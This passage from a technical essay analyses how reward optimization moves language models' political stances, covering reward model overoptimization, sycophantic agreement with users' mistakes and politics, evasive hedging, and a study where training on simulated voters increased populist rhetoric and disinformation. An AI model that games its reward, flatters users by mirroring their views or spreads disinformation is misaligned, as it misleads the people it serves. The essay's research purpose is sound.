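where p is the trait's share of the base policy's answers. The sign depends only on the difference in mean rewards, and the speed depends on how mixed the base policy is. A model that agrees with a user's mistake half the time moves about 13 times as fast as one that agrees 2% of the time, for the same difference in reward. A model that reliably knows the answer has little agreement for training to amplify.

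Strong optimization can reverse the direction of the shift, because the exponential gives rare, very high rewards more and more weight. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. For example, suppose half of the base policy's answers agree with the user and earn a reward of 1. Of the correcting answers, 99% earn 0 and 1% earn 5. Agreement has the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.05, and at η = 0.5 its share rises from 50% to 60%. Above η ≈ 1.05 its share is below 50%, and at η = 2 it is 3%, because the rare corrections that earn 5 now outweigh everything else. The same reversal occurs in best-of-N, where the selected answer agrees with the user 92% of the time with 4 samples, 73% with 64 and 8% with 500.

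The same could happen with stance, in either direction. For example, most strong answers to the minimum-wage question might be crude and score badly, while a few are argued very well and score higher than any mild answer. Light training would then make the model milder, and heavy training would make it more extreme. A developer who checked for drift early and found the model getting milder could not assume the trend would continue.

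### A test on factual agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on trivia questions and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and to correct mistakes. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

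The rewards favored correction on most prompts, but agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model. The overall effect of training on agreement depends on the size of the gaps in mean reward and on how mixed the model's answers are, and these percentages don't measure either.

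Next they sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, that model agreed with users more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the gap was measured on answers that another model wrote under explicit instructions, and it still predicted how agreement changed in answers written without such instructions. In a separate comparison, a model agreed more after RLHF than before it. This is weaker evidence, because training changes many things at once.

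The two instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models might give the agreeing answers higher scores for their encouraging tone, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. This wouldn't undermine the prediction about drift, because optimization depends on the total reward, whatever its cause. But it makes the 30–40% figure an uncertain measure of how much agreement itself raises the reward.

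*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Whether annotators preferred more or less validating answers, and by how much, depended on the validity of the user's claim, the subject and how they gave their ratings.

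The experiment by Shapira and colleagues tests agreement on questions of fact, not the strength of a stance. Their theorem applies equally well to strength, but neither their data nor their mixed-pair statistic separates mild from emphatic agreement.

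## What overoptimization adds

The covariance rule predicts which way training will move a model's stance, but not whether people will like the result. A model that ends up at 0.8 on the minimum wage may hold the stance raters wanted, or a much stronger one.

### Faithful drift and overoptimization

If raters are directional and their true approval of an answer is s, training on a learned reward of s raises both the mean stance and average approval from 0 to 0.8 at η = 20. This drift is faithful to the raters' preferences, so a more accurate reward model would produce the same result.

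If the raters' approval instead peaks at 0.4 and the reward model doesn't capture the peak, the same training produces the same model, but approval falls once the mean stance passes 0.4, which is overoptimization. Researchers need new human judgments of the strong answers to tell the two cases apart, because the model and its reward scores are identical in both.

Shapira and colleagues draw a related distinction based on where the reward comes from. When a program checks answers, such as by running tests on code, a reward that favors bad answers is a specification failure. When the reward comes from people's preferences, they regard any systematic tilt as a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. This supports the faithful reading, but only for the kinds of answers that raters compared. If raters saw mostly mild answers, the comparisons can hide a peak in their preferences, and the reward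 for strong answers is an extrapolation that may not reflect anyone's view.

An inaccurate reward doesn't always cause overoptimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. If directional raters' approval is s and the learned reward is 2s, KL-penalized training has the same effect as doubling η, but approval still rises throughout.

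*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large US study of contentious issues, found that moving from one-sided to balanced answers lowered approval by less than 10%. So either people only weakly prefer stronger statements of their own side, or their approval levels off before answers become one-sided. If approval levels off, overoptimization would be likely. If the preference is just weak, the drift would reflect what raters prefer, but it would be slow and they would gain little from it.

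### When the reward misses a peak

Take the earlier base policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Let true approval be −(s − 0.4)² and the learned reward be s. As before, training moves the mean to 0.04η and leaves the spread alone. Ignoring the end of the scale, this gives

average approval = −(0.04η − 0.4)² − 0.04.

The first term is the squared distance from the mean stance to the peak, and the second is the variance of the answers.

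| Pressure (η) | Average learned reward | Average approval | Correlation of the two across answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.82 |
| 20 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.94 |

Raters' approval is highest at η = 10. Between η = 10 and η = 20, the learned reward doubles, but approval falls back to exactly where it was before training. Raters now find the model's stance too strong, whereas before training they found it too weak.

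The last column shows why a developer might not anticipate this. Only about 2% of the base policy's answers lie beyond 0.4, so the learned reward and approval agree almost perfectly across that policy's answers. A developer who checked the reward model against fresh ratings of them would find a correlation of 0.94. But the same reward model is useless for ranking the policy's answers at η = 10, and it ranks them in nearly reverse order at η = 20.

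Best-of-N overshoots much more slowly. It takes about 27 samples for the mean stance to reach 0.4, and thousands for it to reach 0.8.

To compare this example with published experiments, it helps to replace η with d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in approval over the base policy is then

0.226d − 0.08d²,

which is highest at a KL divergence of 2 and back to zero at 8.

### The measured curves

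Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized against them, and tracked the gold score. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

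For best-of-N, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The stance example has the same form, with α = 0.226 and β = 0.08. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) fitted better. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

None of these experiments measured stance, but the paper discusses a similar problem with length. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even at lengths where it no longer helps. A reward model could likewise miss the point beyond which a stronger stance stops being better. Gao and colleagues also note that their setup captures only the gap between the reward model and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people intend. If the gold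 model itself had favored ever stronger stances, their curves would have shown drift toward an extreme as improvement.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

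*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* added the amount of data. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, it found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Past a KL divergence of about log M, more optimization brings no further gain and risks a loss. More data raises this limit only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises the predicted ceiling by about 40%.

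This rule probably understates the danger of a missed peak. The theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so it can't represent approval that rises and then falls as a stance gets stronger. When a peak is missed, which answers raters compare matters more than how many they compare, as the earlier example of a line and a distant peak showed. The experiments also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted answers without training a policy.

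Approval doesn't have to rise and then fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible patterns, and a learned reward of s can produce all of them:

| Approval as pressure increases | Example |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Directional raters who favor a raise |
| Rises, then falls | Approval peaks at 0.4 and the model starts at 0 |
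| Falls throughout | Approval peaks at 0.4 and the model starts at 0.7 |
| Falls, then rises | Raters like firm answers on either side and the model starts mildly opposed |

True reward can change direction more than once during training, although their theorem allows at most one change, whatever the reward's shape. In one example, the raters are the two camps from earlier, at −0.7 and 0.7 with bell-shaped utilities, and a model with the usual spread starts at −0.5. As training moves the model up the scale, average approval falls from 0.36 to 0.13 at neutral, climbs to 0.42 near the second camp, and then falls again. The theorem holds for best-of-N and exponential reweighting when approval has at most one turning point. But a developer with polarized raters can't assume that the first peak in approval is the highest, or that a decline will continue.

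### When the peak is in the wrong place

A reward model may also learn that approval has a peak but put it in the wrong place. Suppose it learns −(s − 0.1)² when the true function is −(s − 0.4)².

| Pressure (η) | Mean stance | Spread | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0 | −0.09 |

Approval rises here and then levels off without falling, so this isn't overoptimization in the strict sense. It levels off 0.09 below the best result, the square of the 0.3 distance between the two peaks.

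Training can lower average approval if the model starts at a better position than the one it is trained toward. A model that starts at 0.4 has an average approval of −0.04, and heavy training toward 0.1 lowers that to −0.09, the lowest it gets. If the learned reward were s instead, the same model would reach the end of the scale at η = 15, with an average approval of −0.40.

Optimizing toward the misplaced peak also makes the answers more uniform. More than a third of the gain in approval between η = 0 and η = 100 comes from this narrower spread, because squared distance penalizes any variation around the mean. But everyone who asks the question will now hear almost the same position, however many times they ask. Uniformity also makes the mistake harder to find, since raters who compare answers that all lie close to 0.1 have little opportunity to show that they would prefer 0.4.

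*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without a KL penalty, the diversity of a model's outputs on planning tasks kept declining during training. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training tasks. The peak may also be slightly misplaced in a released model. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that after alignment training, a model's scores on a partisanship probe clustered near 0.169, slightly to the Republican side, although its answers to all 84 prompts were balanced. However, the error could just as well be in the probe's zero point.

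### From moderation to evasion

Stance is only one of the features that affect a reward. Once it peaks, any further increase in reward has to come from the others.

Suppose the learned reward is −(s − 0.4)² + 0.1h, where h measures how balanced an answer looks, in standard deviations of the base policy. By the covariance rule, average reward rises with η at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. Stance and h are independent, so each contributes separately to that variance. Changes in stance account for 74% of the increase at the start of training, 16% at η = 20 and less than 1% at η = 100. By then the average answer looks ten standard deviations more balanced than the base policy's.

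If the stance reward is s instead, stance accounts for 80% of the increase at any pressure. Excess pressure therefore mostly makes the stance more extreme when the reward is monotone. When the reward is single-peaked, it leads the model to do more of whatever else earns reward. If looking balanced earns reward, the model may add caveats and remarks about how complicated the issue is until the reader can't tell what it concludes.

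An answer that says nothing has a stance of 0, so it loses no reward when the peak is at neutral but loses 0.16 when the peak is at 0.4. This fits the hedging that Phan and colleagues saw under their midpoint reward. They also saw a similar trade-off without any training. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its score for treating opposing topics with similar rhetoric rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

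The way developers pool ratings may add to the problem. Halpern and colleagues mention that critics of the Borda rule say it favors bland options because it tends toward compromise.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The share of responses that gave a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 11%. Their proof that not committing is the best strategy under such a reward assumes that committing doesn't affect the rewarded features, but in that case the KL penalty they used would favor keeping the original 90%. The more likely cause is a limit of 256 tokens (word pieces) per response. Because the training rewarded length, responses grew until they reached the limit, and the answer, which came last, was cut off. The experiment shows that a reward can suppress a model's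 answers without penalizing them, but not that the model learned to prefer evasion.

Reward models can penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt.

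Reward models seem to treat vagueness differently. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that made many general ones, mostly to scientific questions. Four reward models favored the vague answers more than people did, and their preferences differed from those of the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. The two studies' results are compatible because a vague answer can still sound confident. An evasive answer about the minimum wage that scores well might therefore say that a raise "affects workers, businesses and communities in important ways" rather than "I'm not sure." Neither study tested contested political questions, where raters may be more tolerant of doubt.

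### Early stopping, stronger penalties and ensembles

Stopping training early and strengthening the KL penalty both reduce optimization pressure. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping.

Whether less pressure helps depends on the error in the reward. If the reward missed a peak at 0.4, cutting η from 20 to 10 raises average approval from −0.20 to −0.04. If it put the peak at 0.1, cutting η from 100 to 10 lowers average approval from −0.10 to −0.15, though it doubles the spread of answers. If the raters are directional, less pressure gives them less of what they want. A developer who still prefers a milder model then needs a reason other than the ratings.

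A developer can't use the learned reward to decide when to stop optimizing, because it keeps rising past the best point. Khalaf and colleagues show that, for a version of best-of-N with adjustable pressure, the best point is where true and learned reward have zero correlation across the selected answers, as they do at η = 10 in the stance example. Their method for finding this point needs a sample of answers with both true and learned scores, and for stance the true scores have to come from people. In one of their tests, choosing the pressure well improved true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-N from about 50 samples onward, even though learned and true reward disagreed only for the top 5% of answers.

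Some developers combine several reward models into an ensemble, hoping that their errors will differ and average out. If five models learn rewards that peak at stance strengths scattered around 0.4, the average reward peaks near 0.4. But if all five learn from the same mild answers, they may all learn a reward that rises in a straight line with the strength of the stance, and then the average rises too. Fein and colleagues also note that ensembles can't single out and remove a particular bias.

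New ratings can reveal a peak in approval that the reward model missed, because the trained model now gives strong answers for people to judge. At η = 15, the mean stance is 0.6. If approval peaks at 0.4, a line fitted to ratings of these answers would have a slope of about −0.4, and the next round of training would move the model back toward milder stances. Ratings from directional raters would instead confirm the original slope. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less than the last.

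## What happens in experiments and in released models

Several audits have found that reward models favor some political views over others, but few have tested whether the reward keeps rising as a stance gets stronger. The best evidence that a rising reward shifts a model's positions comes from experiments where researchers chose the reward. Released models are harder to interpret because their developers change many things at once and rarely publish what the reward favored.

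### What reward models favor

Fulay and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, scored left-leaning and right-leaning statements with open reward models trained on ordinary preference data. The left-leaning statements tended to score higher, and the gap was larger for larger models. Reward models the researchers trained on truthfulness datasets also tended to score left-leaning statements higher, so the raters' politics may not fully explain the gap.

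A preference for one side doesn't show that the reward rises with strength. Suppose an auditor scores two opposite statements about the minimum wage, one at s and one at −s. If the reward is the line 0.4 × s, the supportive statement scores 0.8 × s higher. If the reward is −(s − 0.2)², which peaks at very mild support, the gap is

−(s − 0.2)² + (s + 0.2)² = 0.8 × s,

exactly the same. More extreme pairs don't help, because the gap grows at the same rate in both cases. Any penalty that depends only on strength is equal for the two statements and cancels out, so only a comparison within one side can reveal it.

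Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions seven open reward models match. The questions came from surveys of Americans, and the answers to each had a natural order. Elle scored every answer with each reward model, turned the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, and compared the resulting distribution with the answers of each of 60 groups. On average, the reward models matched moderates better than conservatives or liberals, and people who called themselves very conservative or very liberal were among the worst-matched groups.

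This result fits a reward that peaks near the center, but a reward model with no preference would give much the same ranking. If a reward model scores five ordered answers to a question equally, each gets a probability of 20%. A moderate group whose answers split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% then gets a match of 0.90, while a committed group that splits 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60% gets 0.65. The result does count against a reward that rises steeply toward the same side on most questions, since the committed group on that side would then have been among the best matched, but it can't distinguish a gentle slope from a peak. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024, from reward models that are now old.

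Elle then added a description of a person, such as their sex or age, to the prompt to test whether the rewards would shift toward the opinions of that person's group. The effects were small, and most reward models matched a group's opinions better without the description. Training on a reward can make a model adapt its opinions to a user's identity only if the reward varies with identity, and these rewards hardly did. They may still respond to an opinion the user states outright, which Elle didn't test.

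### Training a model to take a side

An early training experiment in *ZYN* (Gallego, 2023) used the small model GPT-Neo-2.7B and 20 survey questions about guns, some for training and the rest for evaluation. A second language model, the critic, read each answer along with the question "Is the AI against guns?" The reward was based on the probability that the critic would reply "Yes" instead of "No". Gallego trained one copy of the model to raise this probability and another to lower it. The average probability of an anti-gun view rose from 0.39 to 0.72 in the first copy and fell to 0.14 in the second.

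The sizes of these shifts fit the theory well. For a yes-or-no trait with a fixed gap in reward, the best-policy formula multiplies the odds of the trait by e^(η × gap), so reversing the reward should move the log odds equally far in the opposite direction. If we take the averages at face value, the log odds rose by 1.39 in one run and fell by 1.37 in the other. With only two runs and 20 questions, the close match may be partly luck.

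Gallego's reward rises with how clearly an answer opposes guns, which is related to how strongly it opposes them but not the same. When the question was whether every citizen should have a gun, an answer that began "I don't think so" scored 0.78, and another that said the speaker would "never, ever" want one scored 0.99. Once an answer's side is unmistakable, the reward can barely rise further.

The same critic supplied both the reward and the measurement, so some of the shift could come from text that the critic scores highly even though it doesn't express a clearer opinion. Gallego had already seen this kind of failure in preliminary experiments, where a reward based only on the critic's score for "Yes" made training collapse because answers that raised that score also raised the score for "No".

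### Varying the slope

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, varied the slope of a political reward while keeping everything else fixed. They began with the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, a long document about how the model should behave. From it they derived a list of behaviors that a language model can score one by one, and used 89 of them. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores. Two of the behaviors are how fully an answer argues the conservative side (g_right) and how fully it argues the liberal side (g_left). To change the political lean, they used

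r = r₀ + (β/2) × σ × (g_right − g_left),

where r₀ is the starting reward, σ is its standard deviation over the candidate answers, and β is the weight they varied. This is a directional reward by construction. At β = 1, an extra point of conservative over liberal argument is worth half a standard deviation of the starting reward, and at β = 3 it is worth one and a half.

An earlier draft of the list had a single score for political balance. Gaebler and colleagues split that score in two because an answer that argues both sides well and an answer that argues neither would look equally balanced. In the formula above, both answers still have a difference of zero, so their rewards can differ only through the starting reward.

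The experiment used 2,000 questions on 25 families of US political topics and three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each question, the researchers prepared a pool of candidate answers that differed in how fully they argued each side. They then trained the model on 1,000 questions to imitate the answer with the highest reward. They repeated this for β of −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and for infinite weights in both directions. At an infinite weight, the choice of answer depends on the difference between the two argument scores, and the starting reward is used only to break ties. Another AI model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like the trained model's new answers better, on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative).

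As β increased, all three models moved from liberal toward conservative answers. Gemma and Qwen covered at least the whole range that Gaebler and colleagues found among existing models on the same questions. The shift also appeared on seven families of topics left out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. So a slope that a model learns from raters who reward one side's arguments on taxes and immigration could also change its answers on abortion.

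The questions, candidate answers and training procedure were the same at every weight, so the change in lean must come from either the reward or random variation between runs, as each setting was run only once. Among the experiments here, this is the most direct evidence that a steeper slope produces a stronger lean. It is weaker evidence that individual answers become more extreme, because lean is an average.

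The fixed pools also make the experiment different from ordinary RLHF. The 200 questions used to fit the starting reward had 1,800 political answers, or nine per question. Some of the instructions for writing them asked for a brief argument on one side and a strong one on the other, so one-sided answers were always available. A model that usually hedges might produce only one in a hundred attempts. The fixed pools therefore make it easier for the reward to move the model at first, but they also limit how far it can move, because even an infinite weight can only select the most one-sided answer in the pool. In on-policy training, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and the reward can keep favoring the strongest of them. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how their rewards would behave in on-policy training, including whether stronger pressure would lead to reward hacking.

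They also varied the weight on helpfulness in the same models. Changing the political weight had little effect on how harmful the answers were, but a larger weight on helpfulness moved some of the most conservative models, particularly Gemma, back toward liberal answers. The covariance rule predicts this if answers that score as more helpful also tend to be more liberal. In that case, a developer could shift a model's politics by adjusting a nonpolitical part of the reward.

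### Training on simulated voters

Unlike the researchers in those experiments, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, let an audience decide what to reward. They gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, biographies of real candidates for the US Congress and asked for campaign statements. For each candidate, 20 voters simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each with a different life story, chose between two statements. In the simpler of two methods, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the statement that most voters preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the reasons the voters gave.

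They then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new candidates. GPT-4o checked each statement for populist rhetoric and for disinformation.

| Model and method | Gain in vote share (points) | Populist statements | Statements with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation | 2.4 | 26.7% → 30.0% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, imitation | 4.2 | 23.0% → 24.5% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
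| Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

The paper's summary reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. The vote gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The increases in populism and disinformation come from Qwen trained with imitation, whose vote share rose only 2.4 points. Those two increases are also relative; in absolute terms, populist statements became 3.3 percentage points more common and disinformation 1.3 points more common.

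Both statements in a pair were for the same candidate, and so presumably for the same side. Voters were therefore often choosing between a milder and a stronger version of one position, the comparison missing from studies of chatbot ratings. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained models described the same candidate as opposing the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

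The table allows a rough estimate of how much the voters liked populism. If a share p of the model's statements are populist, and a populist statement beats a non-populist one with probability w, then the share among the winners is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

For Qwen, p is 0.267 and the share after imitation is 0.300, which gives w ≈ 0.58. For Llama, w is about 0.54. Both values of w hold only if each trained model exactly reproduced the mix of winning statements. They suggest a mild preference, which led to a small shift after one round of choosing between two statements. Choosing the better of two is also very weak selection, with a KL divergence of at most 0.19 before training. Further rounds could add to the shift, but El and Zou ran only one.

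El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a life story. Populist rhetoric rose again, by 19% on average across the four runs. Disinformation showed no average change, with results ranging from −12% to +8%. The effect on populism is therefore more reliable than the effect on disinformation.

Populist rhetoric is only a loose proxy for the strength of a stance. The check records only whether a statement is populist, and a statement can set "the people" against an elite while proposing a modest policy. The simulated voters may also have preferred the populist statements for being more specific, and real voters might choose differently. El and Zou tested their method on people only for sales pitches, where people preferred the trained Llama model's text in 56% of 925 comparisons.

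### Strong views that cancel out

*Large Language Models Are Often Politically Extreme, Usually Ideologically Inconsistent, and Persuasive Even in Informational Contexts* (2025) compared 31 models with US legislators, judges and voters. It found that the models' overall lean was small because their extreme views on particular topics offset one another.

Directional raters could produce this pattern. Suppose their average position is 0.1 on the minimum wage and −0.1 on immigration. With enough optimization pressure, the model ends up at 1 on the minimum wage and −1 on immigration, which average to 0. If the same raters judge by distance, the model ends up near 0.1 and −0.1, which also average to 0. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires looking at the answers on each topic rather than the overall lean.

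But a test that forces a choice can make a mild view look extreme. If a model assigns slightly more probability to "yes" than to "no" and the tester always takes the most likely answer, the model will answer yes every time. On a set of yes-or-no questions about one topic, a model with a weak but consistent preference would therefore give the same answers as a model with a strong one. Models could also pick up one-sided views on individual topics from internet text, before raters score any of their answers.

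By contrast, a 2026 Financial Times analysis found that chatbots draw partisans toward the center. The two findings may be compatible, since the earlier one concerns the positions models take and this one concerns their effect on people who already hold strong views. If a chatbot gives a committed progressive and a committed conservative the same answer, that answer will usually be milder than at least one of their positions. If it lies between the two, it pulls both people toward the middle. This could happen even with an answer of 0.6 on the minimum wage, provided that the supporter is at 0.9. A model can therefore moderate strong partisans without being near neutral, and this effect doesn't show what the raters rewarded.

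### A lean that depends on the test

Barmettler found that models leaned left on a Swiss policy questionnaire but closer to the center on 48 real referenda. For the eight flagship models that took both tests, the correlation between how far right a party is and how much a model agreed with it averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and 0.34 on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which way it leaned on the referenda, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

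*The Neutral Mask* argues that the left lean found in many studies may be a product of forced-choice questions, which prevent a model from setting out both sides. Barmettler's results suggest that this can't fully explain the lean, because both of his tests forced a choice and still gave conflicting results. The questionnaire offered "rather yes" and "rather no", while the referenda allowed only yes or no. This difference may explain part of the change in the size of the agreement scores, but Barmettler finds that the change in direction doesn't depend on it. A more likely reason is that a referendum concerns a particular law with particular drawbacks. A model may endorse a general goal but reject a specific plan to reach it, as voters often do.

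Other results make it doubtful that each model has a single stance to uncover. The share of referenda on which a model gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages ranged from 50% (Mistral Large) to 98% (GPT-5.4). GPT-5.4 also voted with the Swiss majority 98% of the time, but that figure may partly reflect memory, since the referenda took place between 2021 and 2026 and many of the results may have been in its training data.

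If the reward had pushed every model strongly toward one side, the models should have favored that side on both tests. The results seem more consistent with a weak lean, because the wording of a question can then change the answer. However, neither test measured how strongly a model would argue for its choice in an open-ended answer.

### Compression in Llama 3.1

*The Neutral Mask* also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. It scored the model's internal activity along a direction that separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. On 84 unfinished sentences, mostly about politics, history or science, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25. After alignment training, they ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, and their standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

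The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the proposal "a disaster for the American people", and on abortion access it argued for "a right, not a privilege". The aligned model described the health care proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion question. The two models gave similar advice on how to cook a steak.

A single-peaked reward would also narrow the spread of stances around a middle position. But the spread here is across different questions, not repeated answers to the same one, and the reward may not have caused the narrowing. Meta's alignment training for this model included imitation of written examples, imitation of the best of several sampled answers, and direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If the written examples were balanced, imitation alone could have produced most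 of the narrowing. The measure adds some doubt too, because the researcher fitted the partisan direction only to the aligned model, so scores on it may not mean the same thing for the base model.

Alignment training didn't remove the partisan direction. When the researcher strengthened a feature linked to attacks on Joe Biden, the partisan score moved by the same amount in the base model and the aligned model, but only the base model's text changed. That text called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the aligned model's text still described their purpose. In the researcher's earlier work, pushing the aligned model along the whole partisan direction did affect its output and sometimes reversed its stance.

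This is roughly what we would expect from the best-policy formula. Multiplying an answer's probability by an exponential can make that probability very small but never zero, so a model trained toward balance can still give partisan answers under the right conditions. A developer who later trained the same model on a directional reward would not have to teach it partisanship from scratch. The result comes from one small model, though, and other companies' training may work differently.

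### Answers that follow the user's politics

A model that gives balanced answers by default may still take sides when given information about the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 political dilemmas. They gave each model the user's political group (one of nine), the user's opinion, or both, and compared its answers with those it gave without this information. Three AI judges scored each answer from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

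All 13 models moved toward the side they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi-K2.5's answers to right-leaning and left-leaning groups differed by 15.8 points, and Mistral Small's by 4.0. Most models also moved toward a stated opinion, but the models that moved most were often different ones. Llama 3.3 70B, which responded little to group labels, had the largest gap between its answers to users with opposite opinions, at 10.3 points. Kimi-K2.5 moved against the user's opinion, with a gap of −5.2, so an audit that used only stated opinions would have missed most of its sycophancy.

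The shift was generally larger for groups further from the center. Both rules predict this pattern, so it doesn't show that the models were trained by directional raters. Suppose people rate answers to their own prompts, and the base policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 as before. If a user at v judges by direction, training moves the mean stance for that user to 0.04ηv. If the user judges by distance, it moves to 2ηv/(25 + 2η). At η = 20 the means are 0.8v and 0.62v, both proportional to the user's own position. The rules become distinguishable only at higher η. At η = 50, the first gives 2v, twice as strong as the user's own view, and the second gives 0.8v. Fu and colleagues scored only the answers. To tell the rules apart, an auditor would have to place users and answers on the same scale and look for answers more extreme than the user's own position.

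One of their results resembles what a reward with a peak would produce. Six of the 13 models moved less for the most conservative group than for the second most conservative, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. Fu and colleagues read the answers and found that the most conservative label made these models more detached and analytical. The drop may reflect caution about that label rather than a general limit on strength.

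Following the user also made the answers more one-sided. With no information about the user, the judges found that 18% of answers treated one position as the only defensible one, and 9% left out one side's facts or arguments. These shares rose to 38% and 28% when the user stated an opinion, and to 30% and 20% when the model knew only the user's group.

None of this shows that training on ratings caused the mirroring. The instructions asked for an opinion and said the analysis was for a user with the background described, which a cooperative model could take as a request to tailor the answer. Gaebler and colleagues provide better evidence on the role of the reward, although on a different task. They had each of their three models rank answers according to Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, and fitted a reward to each model's rankings. Although all three models applied the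 same constitution, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

They then trained the models again with a penalty for sycophancy. Afterward, the models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. This was true even for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. The result shows that the reward can control how far a model follows its user. This result and the best-of-N test on factual claims by Shapira and colleagues make the reward a plausible cause of political mirroring too, but neither experiment measured political mirroring.

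If mirroring is common in everyday use, it should weaken the pull toward the center that the Financial Times reported, because users would get answers closer to their own side. A chatbot may therefore moderate people less when they tell it more about themselves.

### Causes other than the reward

Only two studies, one by Gallego and one by Gaebler and colleagues, changed the direction or slope of a political reward and kept the rest of training the same. Both used rewards that favor one side. Phan and colleagues used a reward that peaks at the midpoint, but they trained a different model with a different method. No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on both one-sided and peaked rewards, so the predicted difference between them remains untested under heavy optimization pressure, where it matters most. El and Zou's results don't separate their simulated voters' preferences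 from the effect of training on them. The studies of released models didn't vary a reward, and other causes could explain each of their findings.

Training data is one such cause. All 66 models tested with Barmettler's questionnaire fell within a narrow region to the left of the average member of parliament, and neither the developer's country nor whether the model was open made a detectable difference. Chinese, American and French models should differ more than this if the politics of each company's raters determined the lean. Overlapping training text or training on one another's outputs would explain the similarity more easily. Still, raters in different countries could share preferences, such as for cautious and considerate answers, that happen to score as left of center.

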